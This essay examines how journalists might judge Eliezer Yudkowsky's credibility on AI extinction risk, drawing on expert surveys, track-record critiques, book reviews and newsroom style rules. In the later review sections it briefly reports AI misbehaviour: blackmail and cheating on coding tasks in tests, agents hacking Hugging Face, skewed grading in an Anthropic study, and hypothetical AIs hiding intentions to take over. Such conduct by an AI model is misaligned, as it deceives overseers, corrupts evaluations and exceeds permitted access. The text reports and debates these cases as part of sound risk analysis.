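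Skills do sometimes carry over. In an experiment that Ballantyne describes, boys at a Cincinnati school shot BB guns at an underwater target. Some had first learned how water bends light, which makes the target appear to be in the wrong place. When the experimenters changed the depth, those boys adjusted in fewer shots than the others, because the principle also applied at the new depth.

Yudkowsky formed much of his case by reasoning from principles about how an ideal agent would behave, before anyone had built anything like today's AI. His case depends on whether those principles also hold for the neural networks that companies now train. His long head start is a real advantage if they do, but his reasoning is misdirected if they don't. A reader could not tell which is true from whether he had a degree in computer science.

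In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley are more lenient than Ballantyne. They think trespassers often have the skills and evidence they need, but must also know how and to whom to defer, which means taking other people's opinions and the shape of the existing debate very seriously. This is a better test of an autodidact than schooling, and a reporter can apply it in an interview by asking which specialists have changed the person's mind.

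### Cantrill's charge against Hinton

In *Fool's Expertise*, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026) argues that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most decorated people in the debate, makes claims that go far beyond his expertise. Cantrill had listened to Ezra Klein's interview with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Klein repeatedly asked how Huang could disagree with pioneers like Hinton, and Huang pointed out that Hinton had made wrong predictions. Cantrill thinks Huang should have added that they were wrong because Hinton was speaking outside his field.

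The prediction Cantrill has in mind dates from 2016. In his paraphrase, Hinton forecast that radiology would cease to exist by 2021 and said that nobody should train any more radiologists. Hinton's own words were milder. He said deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, but he did say that people should stop training new ones. Radiologists are still at work, and Cantrill says Hinton could have avoided the mistake by asking what they do, because they do much more than interpret images, and software that reads scans faster leaves them more time for their other work.

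Hinton's forecast combined a claim about how well software would read scans with a claim about what hospitals would then need. He was qualified to make the first claim but went wrong on the second. His warnings about extinction also combine two kinds of claim. His statement that machines may soon be more intelligent than people is about technology he helped to invent, but the odds he gives on everyone dying also depend on assumptions about weapons, biology and politics. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (Satta, 2022) quotes the philosopher Mikkel Gerken's rule that experts speaking outside their field should qualify their testimony when the audience may mistake it for expert testimony.

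Cantrill adds that catastrophes usually involve long chains of causes that run through several fields, so someone who understands one link may not understand the rest. This is a good argument, and it gives sceptics an advantage. If virologists could show that no AI will be able to make a certain kind of pathogen, they would rule out every scenario that depends on one, but no single specialist can show that a whole scenario will happen.

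The advantage shrinks if there are many stories. A chain of four steps, each with a 50% chance, has only a 6% chance of completing. With ten independent chains like that, the chance that at least one completes is 48%. Most real routes to disaster need an AI that people have failed to control, so they are not independent, and the true figure for ten would be lower than 48% but still well above 6%.

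Cantrill recommends a RAND report on extinction risk as a model of how to do better. Its researchers consulted 11 specialists: six in biotechnology, two in nuclear weapons, two in risk analysis and one in climate change. They deliberately left out AI experts to avoid predicting what AI would be able to do, and instead asked what abilities it would need to wipe out humanity. Ballantyne allows this kind of conditional claim. But Cantrill overreaches when he concludes that the report deserves considerably more weight than the forecasts from AI companies, because a study of the abilities AI would need cannot replace an estimate of those it will have.

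Another approach is to ask specialists only about their own specialities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did this with 272 experts, who rated the severity and likelihood of AI risks. They could then choose their top three concerns from all 24 risks, and no risk was chosen by more than 26.8% of them. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns, but twentieth when the relevant specialists rated severity. Part of the reason may be that experts outside a speciality respond to whatever is most prominent, much as the public does.

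### What no degree certifies

Goldman's justification for trusting credentials requires that someone got checkable things right and then trained others. Computer scientists have done this for databases, compilers and neural networks, but not for machines much more intelligent than people, because no such machines have existed. A computer science degree is therefore good evidence that someone understands how present systems work, but weaker evidence that they can predict how their successors will behave.

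The computer scientists with the best credentials don't agree even roughly about AI risk, though they ought to if a degree in the field certified the relevant knowledge. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Bengio's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as 20%, Hinton's as 10–20% and LeCun's as less than 0.01%.

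Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is the most pessimistic person on the list, at 99.9%, compared with more than 95% for Yudkowsky. The figures come partly from Wikipedia and a campaign group, and the people who gave them did not all define catastrophe the same way or have the same period in mind. Different definitions might explain a factor of two or three, but they are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

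People inside the AI companies also disagree about the chance of extinction. According to a note in the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman's essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Anthropic's head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, puts it above 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50%, with no date given. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

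Where researchers work seems to affect their views on AI risk. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Company staff can see unreleased models that many academics can't, but they also have a stronger motive to believe that their work will change everything.

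Academic training may even have discouraged people from studying the question. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic AI researcher recalls that the field's earlier overpromising gave it a bad reputation during the "AI winters". Researchers therefore learned to value rigorous results today over predictions about the future. Such caution is admirable in a scientist, but it also means that someone could complete a doctorate and a distinguished career in AI without seriously considering what very powerful AI might do.

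There is also evidence that experts generally forecast poorly. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites studies in which experts' judgments under uncertainty were not significantly more likely to be true than novices'. These studies would be a bad reason to ignore a radiologist's opinion of a scan, because radiologists see thousands of scans and can find out how the patients fared. Estimates of extinction risk are much closer to the judgments Mizrahi describes.

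The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise, which is more useful here than asking whether someone has a degree. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, such as training a model or designing an experiment. People with interactional expertise can't do the work, but years of talking with those who do have taught them to discuss it equally well. Collins acquired interactional expertise from physicists who study gravitational waves. In a 2006 test, nine researchers in that field compared his answers to technical questions with those of a real physicist. Seven couldn't tell which was which, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

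Yudkowsky has contributory expertise in alignment research, where he has published papers that other researchers use. His predictions are about machine-learning systems, so he would also need at least interactional expertise in machine learning. A reporter can't judge alone whether he has it, but could ask a few people who train large models whether what he says about the models makes sense. Nobody has contributory expertise in superintelligence, which takes authority away from his critics but doesn't give him any.

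### Field's survey

If AI researchers knew the arguments about extinction well and rejected them, a warning from someone without a degree would look weak. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed researchers to find out how well they know these arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. They rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning.

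| Concept | Subject | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it: all | The same: academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Safety | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | Safety | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Safety | 77% | 80% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Machine learning | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | Machine learning | 2% | 0% |
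| Empirical risk minimization | Machine learning | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | Machine learning | 41% | 44% |

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are. It is central to the case for worrying about AI, and most of these experts hardly knew the term. Field's summary overstates the result by reporting that only 21% had heard of the term, when 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

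Respondents may also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of them (51%) agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is much of what instrumental convergence means. Yudkowsky coined the term "coherent extrapolated volition" in 2004 for a proposal to build AI that pursues what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. A researcher who doesn't recognise the term may not have read him. More than 40% of the respondents were just as unfamiliar with two standard ideas in machine learning, so some of this ignorance reflects ordinary specialisation.

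The people who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. That explanation would suit people who warn about AI, because it would mean that their critics only need to learn more about the research.

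The survey doesn't support that conclusion. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers than people who think the subject is silly.

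A handful of respondents may explain most of the correlation. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Only seven of them seem to have answered the questions about beliefs, since the averages Field reports for them are all multiples of one seventh. Naturally, they knew the terms and were worried. If they averaged 3.5 on Field's familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, the gap between them and everybody else would by itself produce a correlation of about −0.19.

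The survey included an experiment that could have shown cause and effect. Field randomly gave each person one of four short readings, including a passage by Stuart Russell on alignment, a vivid scenario of the near future, and an ordinary magazine article that did not mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to show that the readings caused the shift. Only 87 people got past this stage, so each group was small, and five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for knowing the literature. The experiment neither supports nor refutes Field's theory.

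Field's safer finding is that expertise in building AI is different from familiarity with arguments about its dangers. The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning. A critic who says that people like Yudkowsky don't know enough about real systems and an admirer who says that professors haven't read the arguments may both be right.

### The large surveys of AI researchers

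Katja Grace's project AI Impacts has surveyed far more researchers than Field did. The 2,778 people who took part in its 2023 survey had all published at leading AI conferences or journals. One question, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces, was what probability they put on AI advances causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

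Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* says the headlines were all variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Those headlines were inaccurate because the question also covered a permanent loss of power that people might survive. The 5% was also a median, meaning that half the researchers answered 5% or higher and half answered 5% or lower, so it does not show that they agreed on that figure.

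AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that everyone who finished the survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, in some combination of four wordings. So although fewer than half of the participants answered this particular question, that doesn't necessarily mean Grace's team relied on an unusual subset. The median answer was 5% for three of the wordings and 10% for the other. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of something as bad as extinction. The answers therefore don't depend much on phrasing, although they could still be wrong.

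Self-selection is a bigger concern. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put nearly the same question to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, and their median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% range. People who attend a discussion of extinction are more self-selected than researchers who publish conference papers. But if worried researchers were somewhat more willing to fill in Grace's questionnaire, her figures would be too high.

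AI Impacts has since published results from its 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their views in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". It calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the 2,778 people who had taken part a year earlier.

Newer evidence points towards more concern. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI development will outrun people's ability to understand or control it. In September, Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*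 (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems.

Reporters have no good reason to treat the claim that AI might kill everyone as eccentric when it comes from someone without a degree, because thousands of people with the right degrees take the possibility seriously. Their estimates of the risk refute the idea that only unqualified people believe in it. The estimates don't show that the danger is real, since earning a degree doesn't test the ability to forecast it.

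Few of the researchers in the 2023 survey share Yudkowsky's near-certainty. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, so at most about 15% of them can have answered 95% or higher. The real share must be much smaller, because reaching that limit would require almost everyone else to have answered either 0% or 5%. A reporter who wants to challenge his confidence could ask what he knows that nearly all of these researchers have missed. He might have a good answer, but that question is much harder for him than why he left school after eighth grade.

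## Judging a source by predictions, peers and arguments

If Yudkowsky knows something that nearly all AI researchers have missed, his earlier predictions ought to show signs of it. Goldman thought that even a novice could sometimes check such a record. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, examined six of Yudkowsky's past predictions and arguments.

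Garfinkel takes the danger seriously, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few per cent. He also thought some people were too dismissive of Yudkowsky because they made too much of his lack of credentials. But his thesis was that nobody should give Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk more weight than the estimate of any other clever person who has thought about it for a long time.

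### Garfinkel's six cases

The oldest case is a prediction about nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. In an essay he last revised in 1999, at about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010". He considered deliberate misuse virtually certain and the technology powerful enough to destroy the planet, so he wanted someone to build a superintelligence before it arrived. Garfinkel understands this to be a substantial part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded. In early 2001, in a mailing-list reply about what 2008 would bring, Yudkowsky wrote that nanotechnology had moved "waay faster than I expected". The technology had not arrived by 2010, and it still hasn't.

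The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) says Yudkowsky once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". In his essay, that was the date by which he expected the technology to arrive. In 1999 he did predict a disaster, but he wrote "nanowar, before 2015". He quoted that line against himself in a dialogue many years later. The reviewer got the date wrong, but was right that Yudkowsky had expected a catastrophe that never came.

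In 2001 the institute forecast that its own AI would surpass humans some time between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", though it said this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding. The forecast failed, and it belongs to MIRI's record as much as to Yudkowsky's. A year earlier, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 2000) had set a target date of 2010 for the project, with 2005 "being preferable". Missing that target doesn't count as a failed forecast, because Yudkowsky said he was describing how to change the future, not projecting it. MIRI and Yudkowsky also share responsibility for Flare, a programming language that was supposed to solve problems no other language realistically could. Even the writer Gwern, who defends much of Yudkowsky's record in the comments on Garfinkel's post, calls Flare vaporware.

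In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about how advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement finding a few deep insights and writing a program able to rewrite itself. The program would need little computing power and would soon be far ahead of everyone else's. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data, and modern AI depends on enormous amounts of both. But Hanson didn't foresee modern AI either, and he praised Cyc, a project that Garfinkel calls a clear dead end.

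The next two cases are harder to settle because they concern arguments. Yudkowsky recalls that by the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%. Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky's arguments at the time couldn't support such a high figure, because they relied on AI suddenly going from weak to overwhelmingly powerful and didn't answer possible objections to that idea. In 2016 Yudkowsky also gave prominence to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some score. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to using such results to support worries about AI, and Garfinkel agreed that they are little help in predicting how future systems will behave.

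Garfinkel's last complaint is that Yudkowsky has never seemed to take these mistakes into account in public.

### The replies, and how Garfinkel chose his examples

One commenter compared the nanotechnology case to digging up someone's old high-school essays. On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name. Someone else answered that disavowing an opinion doesn't erase a bad prediction from the record. That is correct, but people who notice their mistakes deserve more trust than people who don't. In the later dialogue, Yudkowsky said that his teenage self had at least been "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed".

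But the disavowal doesn't cover everything. Garfinkel cites a recruiting page as evidence that in about 2005 Yudkowsky still expected a very small team of brilliant people to create general AI, using a theory he had developed.

From the start, Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and warned that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. After the discussion, he explained how he had picked them and called leaving this out of the post a significant oversight. Some years earlier, while reading old papers, blog posts and mailing lists, he had got the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. For the post, he used the first examples that came to mind. When he realised that he couldn't show they were typical, he added caveats instead of doing a thorough count. He also conceded that he might drop the case about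 the theorem, and that the post hadn't properly supported its thesis about deference.

Examples chosen this way can show that Yudkowsky has made bad predictions, but not how often he makes them. One critic pointed out that the two clearest failures come from the same very early period. The nanotechnology case still deserves some weight because he was sure then, as he is now, that a new technology would soon kill everyone unless people listened to him.

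Yudkowsky's greatest success was to take the danger of superhuman AI seriously in the early 2000s, when very few computer scientists did. This success consists of others coming to agree with him, since the disaster itself hasn't happened. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who considers Yudkowsky overconfident, wrote that for anyone breaking new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Some of the credit should go to Nick Bostrom. Another commenter found a December 1998 mailing-list exchange in which Yudkowsky argued for letting a superintelligent AI choose its own morality, and Bostrom had to explain that an AI could be highly intelligent without being motivated to act morally.

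The debate with Hanson also looks better for Yudkowsky in some respects than Garfinkel suggests. Gwern points out that today's AI runs on simple, general designs that fit into a few dozen lines of code, and that one large model now does the work of many specialised programs. He thinks this is much closer to what Yudkowsky expected than to what Hanson expected. Paul Christiano thought Hanson was more right about whether progress would be gradual and spread across many groups, but that Hanson's predictions of when advanced AI would arrive looked bad.

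Ngo and Garfinkel disagreed mainly about what a track record is for. Ngo would use it to decide whose ideas deserve attention, and he ranks Yudkowsky near the top even after discounting his confidence. Garfinkel wanted to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon is 5% or 99%, and being the first to take an idea seriously doesn't make someone good at estimating that. A reporter should side with Ngo when deciding whether to interview Yudkowsky, but with Garfinkel when deciding how much weight to give his 99.5% estimate. The estimate matters for Yudkowsky's own proposal, because risking nuclear war to destroy a data centre is much easier to defend if the data centre is almost certain to kill everyone than if the chance is 5%.

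### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

| Probability given | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
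| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |

On the Brier score, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible, a 99% forecast that fails scores 0.98. Someone who says 99% four times and is wrong once averages about 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50% every time.

Nobody can score Yudkowsky's 1999 or 2001 forecasts, because he gave dates without probabilities. A commenter who defended the 2001 forecast thought its range of 2005 to 2020 sounded more like a 70% claim than a 90% one. If so, the penalty for its failure is 0.49 instead of 0.81. Yudkowsky has since avoided giving dates, and has called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He may be right that naming years makes people think less clearly, but avoiding them leaves others with little to check.

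Forecasts of human extinction are even harder to score. If Yudkowsky turns out to be right, nobody will be alive to score his forecast. Anyone who does check will find that all past forecasts of extinction failed, even if humanity survived only by luck. A sceptic's unbroken record of predicting that the world won't end is therefore much less impressive than it looks.

Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast is also conditional. They say everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods. Until somebody does, the forecast is untested, and a ban that worked would keep it that way. Many people would then conclude there had never been any danger. The Guardian's reviewer lists the Y2K computer bug among the predicted catastrophes that proved wrong, but programmers had spent years repairing software beforehand.

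A reporter on deadline can't read 30 years of a source's writing, but needs only a minute to ask the source for a prediction that a critic would dispute and that will prove right or wrong within a year, and to ask how probable the source thinks it is.

### What other experts vouch for

It is quicker to find out what other experts think of Yudkowsky. The third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook discusses his view that designers should build friendliness towards humans into an AI from the start. These two leading computer scientists evidently thought the idea worth explaining to students, though they may not share his estimate of the risk.

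Sam Altman's statement that Yudkowsky played a critical part in the founding of OpenAI is evidence of his influence. Transformer's reviewer gives Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, as an example of someone who found the warnings intoxicating. Garfinkel uses a thought experiment to separate this sort of influence from reliability. Suppose Yudkowsky had written everything he wrote but published none of it, and a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his readers' heads. He would have had no effect on the world, but his beliefs would be just as accurate as they are now. One commenter replied that influence is still some evidence of reliability, because many smart people thought about his opinions and came to agree. That is a fair point about people who agreed with him, but it hardly applies to Altman.

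The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book displays praise from 13 people, nearly all with an impressive title or job. Authors without doctorates, like these two, can use endorsers' credentials in place of their own. Bart Selman, a professor of computer science at Cornell, calls the book "masterfully written and groundbreaking". Readers who don't know how to judge Yudkowsky and Soares can go by Selman's position instead.

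Selman is the only computer science professor among the 13, although Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert who lectures at Harvard, also has relevant expertise. Ben Bernanke, who appears as a Nobel laureate and former chairman of the Federal Reserve, won his prize in economics. Several others held national security posts, and another is the actor Mark Ruffalo.

The book's endorsers also vouch for different things. Jon Wolfsthal, who advised a US president on national security, calls it a compelling case that superhuman AI would "almost certainly" annihilate humanity. Bernanke praises its account of the risks that advanced AI "could pose". Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, says he is sceptical that current AI development will lead to extinction. He adds that this may be a failure of imagination on his part, and that the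 book's proposals deserve serious consideration. If a news story said only that the Pentagon's former AI chief had endorsed the book, most readers would assume he agreed with its title.

An endorsement shows at least that a named person was willing to be associated with a book. It doesn't show that the person checked the argument, and publishers don't print the replies of people who declined. The endorser's independence also matters. Max Tegmark and Daniel Kokotajlo were already campaigning on AI risk, so Shanahan's lukewarm paragraph may be better evidence than Tegmark's unqualified praise. The same problem came up in the comments on Garfinkel's post. One commenter suggested Soares as a second witness because he entered the field much later than Yudkowsky and reached similar conclusions. Another answered that MIRI was unlikely to have made Soares its director if he had disagreed.

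Some of Yudkowsky's peers think much less of him. One person in the same discussion had heard several machine-learning researchers refer to "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky". Book websites don't usually quote remarks like this. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum post *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* asked for more such criticism from people with a background in machine learning, so that background counts as a credential even on a forum where many people share Yudkowsky's worries.

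The doubt about Yudkowsky's competence in modern AI has a factual basis. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk, is a rationalist who worries about superintelligence herself. In her review, *More Was Possible*, she recalls that the AI systems Yudkowsky described in 2008 were programs that people would write by hand, and that for years he was highly sceptical of neural networks, the basis of all the leading models today. He has admitted that this was a mistake. Most AI researchers made it too, but many of them have since spent years training neural networks and finding out where their expectations were wrong, while Yudkowsky has worked mainly on theory.

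Yudkowsky's writing on physics gives a rough idea of how well he can teach himself a subject that others can check. In a long series of posts on quantum mechanics, he argued that the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, is obviously correct. Commenters on Garfinkel's post report that Scott Aaronson, an authority on quantum computing, thought Yudkowsky had most of the technical material right but was too confident in the conclusion. A former professional physicist thought the confidence was justified, and wrote that Yudkowsky kept reaching the same conclusions he himself had reached. If Aaronson is right, Yudkowsky has the same strengths and weaknesses in physics that Ngo sees in his work on AI.

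A reporter can copy names from a page of endorsements in a few minutes, but readers would probably learn more if the reporter called someone who trains large models and isn't on that page.

### What reviewers made of the argument

After going through Yudkowsky's failed predictions, the Guardian's reviewer concedes that "you can be overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right". Finding out whether he is right requires examining his argument, which several reviewers did with little interest in his life story.

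In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the national security site Lawfare, Kraus (2025) finds that the book doesn't settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to designing space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, where a small defect can be fatal before anyone can correct it. They also compare training an AI to evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction but produced people who crave ice cream. Kraus replies that no engineer ever paused evolution to run tests and make changes, as AI developers can with training. On whether an AI would win, Kraus points out that better laboratory security and cheap AI monitors could hinder it. The need to run experiments might also slow it down, although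 Yudkowsky and Soares think it could learn most of what it needed from simulations and existing data.

On the last question, Kraus objects to the book's story about Sable, a fictional AI that takes over the world. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing and there are no meaningful regulations. Kraus finds this seriously implausible with AI that capable. The objection is sound on regulation at least, because Europe's AI Act, which Kraus mentions elsewhere in the review, is already law.

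The book's most disputed claim, which Yudkowsky had already made in the TIME essay, is that humanity gets only one try. Kraus can't see why the authors expect such a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones strong enough to kill everyone. Collier thinks the claim depends on AI progressing very suddenly from below human ability to far above it, an idea the book covers in two sentences in its introduction. Yudkowsky, replying to an earlier version of her review, denied that his arguments depend on such sudden progress.

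Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the same objection using the example of Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but can't take over the world. They expect AIs to spend a long time at a similar stage, during which people will see problems and fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares have answered that if you enslaved a brood of dragons, it wouldn't matter much whether they grew up quickly or slowly, because one day they would look at each other, nod and roast you. This is a good answer only if AIs can hide their intentions until they are powerful enough to act on them, because slow growth helps a great deal if those intentions show earlier.

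These critics have different interests. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate work, and they begin their essay by saying that their opponents accuse them of destroying the world. Collier fears superintelligence, and Kraus used to work at the Center for AI Policy. A wish to defend the industry can't explain why they all object to the same step, though they may have read one another.

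The Mechanize founders mainly object that no evidence could count against the book's theory. In the chapter on why AIs would develop alien goals, they found a fictional dialogue of about 800 words, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, and "effectively zero empirical research". They say Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict language models or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, but always declare their theory compatible with whatever happens. Collier similarly calls the thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". Yudkowsky and Soares now argue that AIs will have strange values because engineers grow them through training instead of designing them, but Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed engineers would design AIs.

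One reader of a copy of the Mechanize essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that an AI might start to deceive people only once it was very capable, so its good behaviour now proves little. This is a reasonable argument for worrying about AI, but it does little to support near-certainty, because its premises are about how real machines will turn out, and nobody can be 99% sure of those by reasoning alone.

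The charge that the theory is unfalsifiable goes too far. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour in current AIs, including blackmail in tests and cheating on coding tasks, as signs of alien drives. The Mechanize founders answer that all six are typically human and that the evidence shows the opposite of what Yudkowsky and Soares claim. If so, evidence can count against the theory. The founders also say that companies have made AI dramatically more controllable by fixing faults in each new version, but the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are a counterexample.

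New experiments can also change a reviewer's mind. The reviewer for the newsletter Changing Lanes had complained that the book never shows why a capable AI must come to want things, then added a note about an Anthropic study that suggested this might be starting to happen. Researchers asked AI models to grade transcripts. The models gave good grades about 74% of the time when a bad grade meant "punishment" for a transcript's author, but only 3% of the time when a good grade meant punishment. The models seem to have had a goal besides accuracy, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares. But the behavior looks like mercy, which is closer to the human drives the Mechanize founders describe than to alien ones.

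Nobody can judge all this in an hour, but a reporter can read two or three reviews by people who dislike each other's politics, find the step they all dispute, and ask the authors about it. For Yudkowsky and Soares, the question would be why engineers couldn't learn what they need from AIs that are dangerous but not yet unstoppable. They reply that this would be like expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars after testing it only on Earth. An engineer who has sent something to Mars could tell the reporter how good that comparison is.

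## Newsroom rules for describing sources, and what labels do to readers

A news story usually has room for only a dozen or so words about who Yudkowsky is, however much the reporter finds out about his predictions and his critics. News organisations publish rules that apply to such descriptions, and psychologists have been testing since the mid-20th century how much they change what readers believe.

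### The published rules

The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, tells reporters in its code of ethics to identify sources clearly, because the public should get "as much information as possible" to judge a source's reliability and motives (SPJ, 2014). Most short labels cover at most one of these. For example, Doocy's phrase at the White House, "an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute", suggests that the source is reliable but doesn't indicate his motives.

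It is also hard to fit "as much information as possible" about a source into one clause, and SPJ doesn't say which facts should take priority. It does tell journalists that neither speed nor format excuses inaccuracy. It asks for special care in promoting or summarising a story, which covers headlines, where several of the worst labels for Yudkowsky and Soares appeared. It also warns against stereotyping and pandering to lurid curiosity, though it gives public figures less control over personal information than it gives private people. SPJ describes its guidance as a guide, "not a set of rules".

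The BBC has been more specific about affiliations. DeSmog's *BBC Updates Editorial Guidelines to Improve Scrutiny of Thinktank Pundits* (2019) reports that the broadcaster told staff not to assume that think tank speakers are unbiased, and to give audiences "appropriate information about their affiliations, funding and particular viewpoints" when relevant. Under that rule, a producer could hardly have introduced Max Tegmark only as an MIT physicist in a discussion of banning superintelligence, since he also runs a think tank that campaigns on AI risk. The rule would also have required a few words about MIRI's aims.

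The BBC issued new guidelines in 2025, so the wording may have changed. According to the magazine Documentary, the new guidelines place impartiality above accuracy. That order matters for labels because a reporter can describe two opponents accurately and still favour one of them.

The Associated Press, whose style rules most American newspapers follow, is mainly concerned with how degrees are written. Florida State University's *Associated Press Style and Department Style* reprints its advice to avoid abbreviations and use a phrase such as "who has a doctorate in history". The phrase is longer than "PhD" but includes the person's subject, which readers need to know when a psychologist or a physicist is talking about AI. The environmental news site Mongabay goes further in *source information*, a page of advice that asks its writers to mention a degree only if it is needed to establish someone's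 credentials, and to keep "Dr." for medical doctors and vets.

A reporter could reasonably either leave out Yudkowsky's schooling or mention it. Mongabay's advice, taken literally, would mean leaving it out, because a missing degree can't establish anyone's credentials. A reporter who followed SPJ might include it on the grounds that readers would otherwise assume a researcher at an institute has a doctorate.

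The Associated Press expanded its stylebook's chapter on AI in May 2026. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) describes new entries that include "AI agent" and "AI slop". These entries will help reporters decide what to call a machine or its output, but not what to call a person who warns about AI.

Trusting News, a project that advises journalists on earning public trust, says that calling a source an "expert" isn't enough, and that reporters should explain why they chose this person over others they could have quoted. To do that, reporters must be able to judge who is an expert without being one in the same field, which a style rule can't teach them. The Reuters Institute (2026) calls this ability "meta expertise".

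The news agency Reuters avoids some loaded labels that most of its readers would accept. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it decided not to call the attackers terrorists. Its editor-in-chief, David Schlesinger, later said the agency had thought the label would add nothing to its vivid description of thousands of deaths, according to The Baron's *Reuters complete handbook of journalism goes online* (2009). Under its handbook, the agency aims for "dispassionate language" so that customers can judge the facts for themselves. The same reasoning applies to "doomer", which adds only an attitude towards Yudkowsky once a reporter has written that he expects AI to kill everyone.

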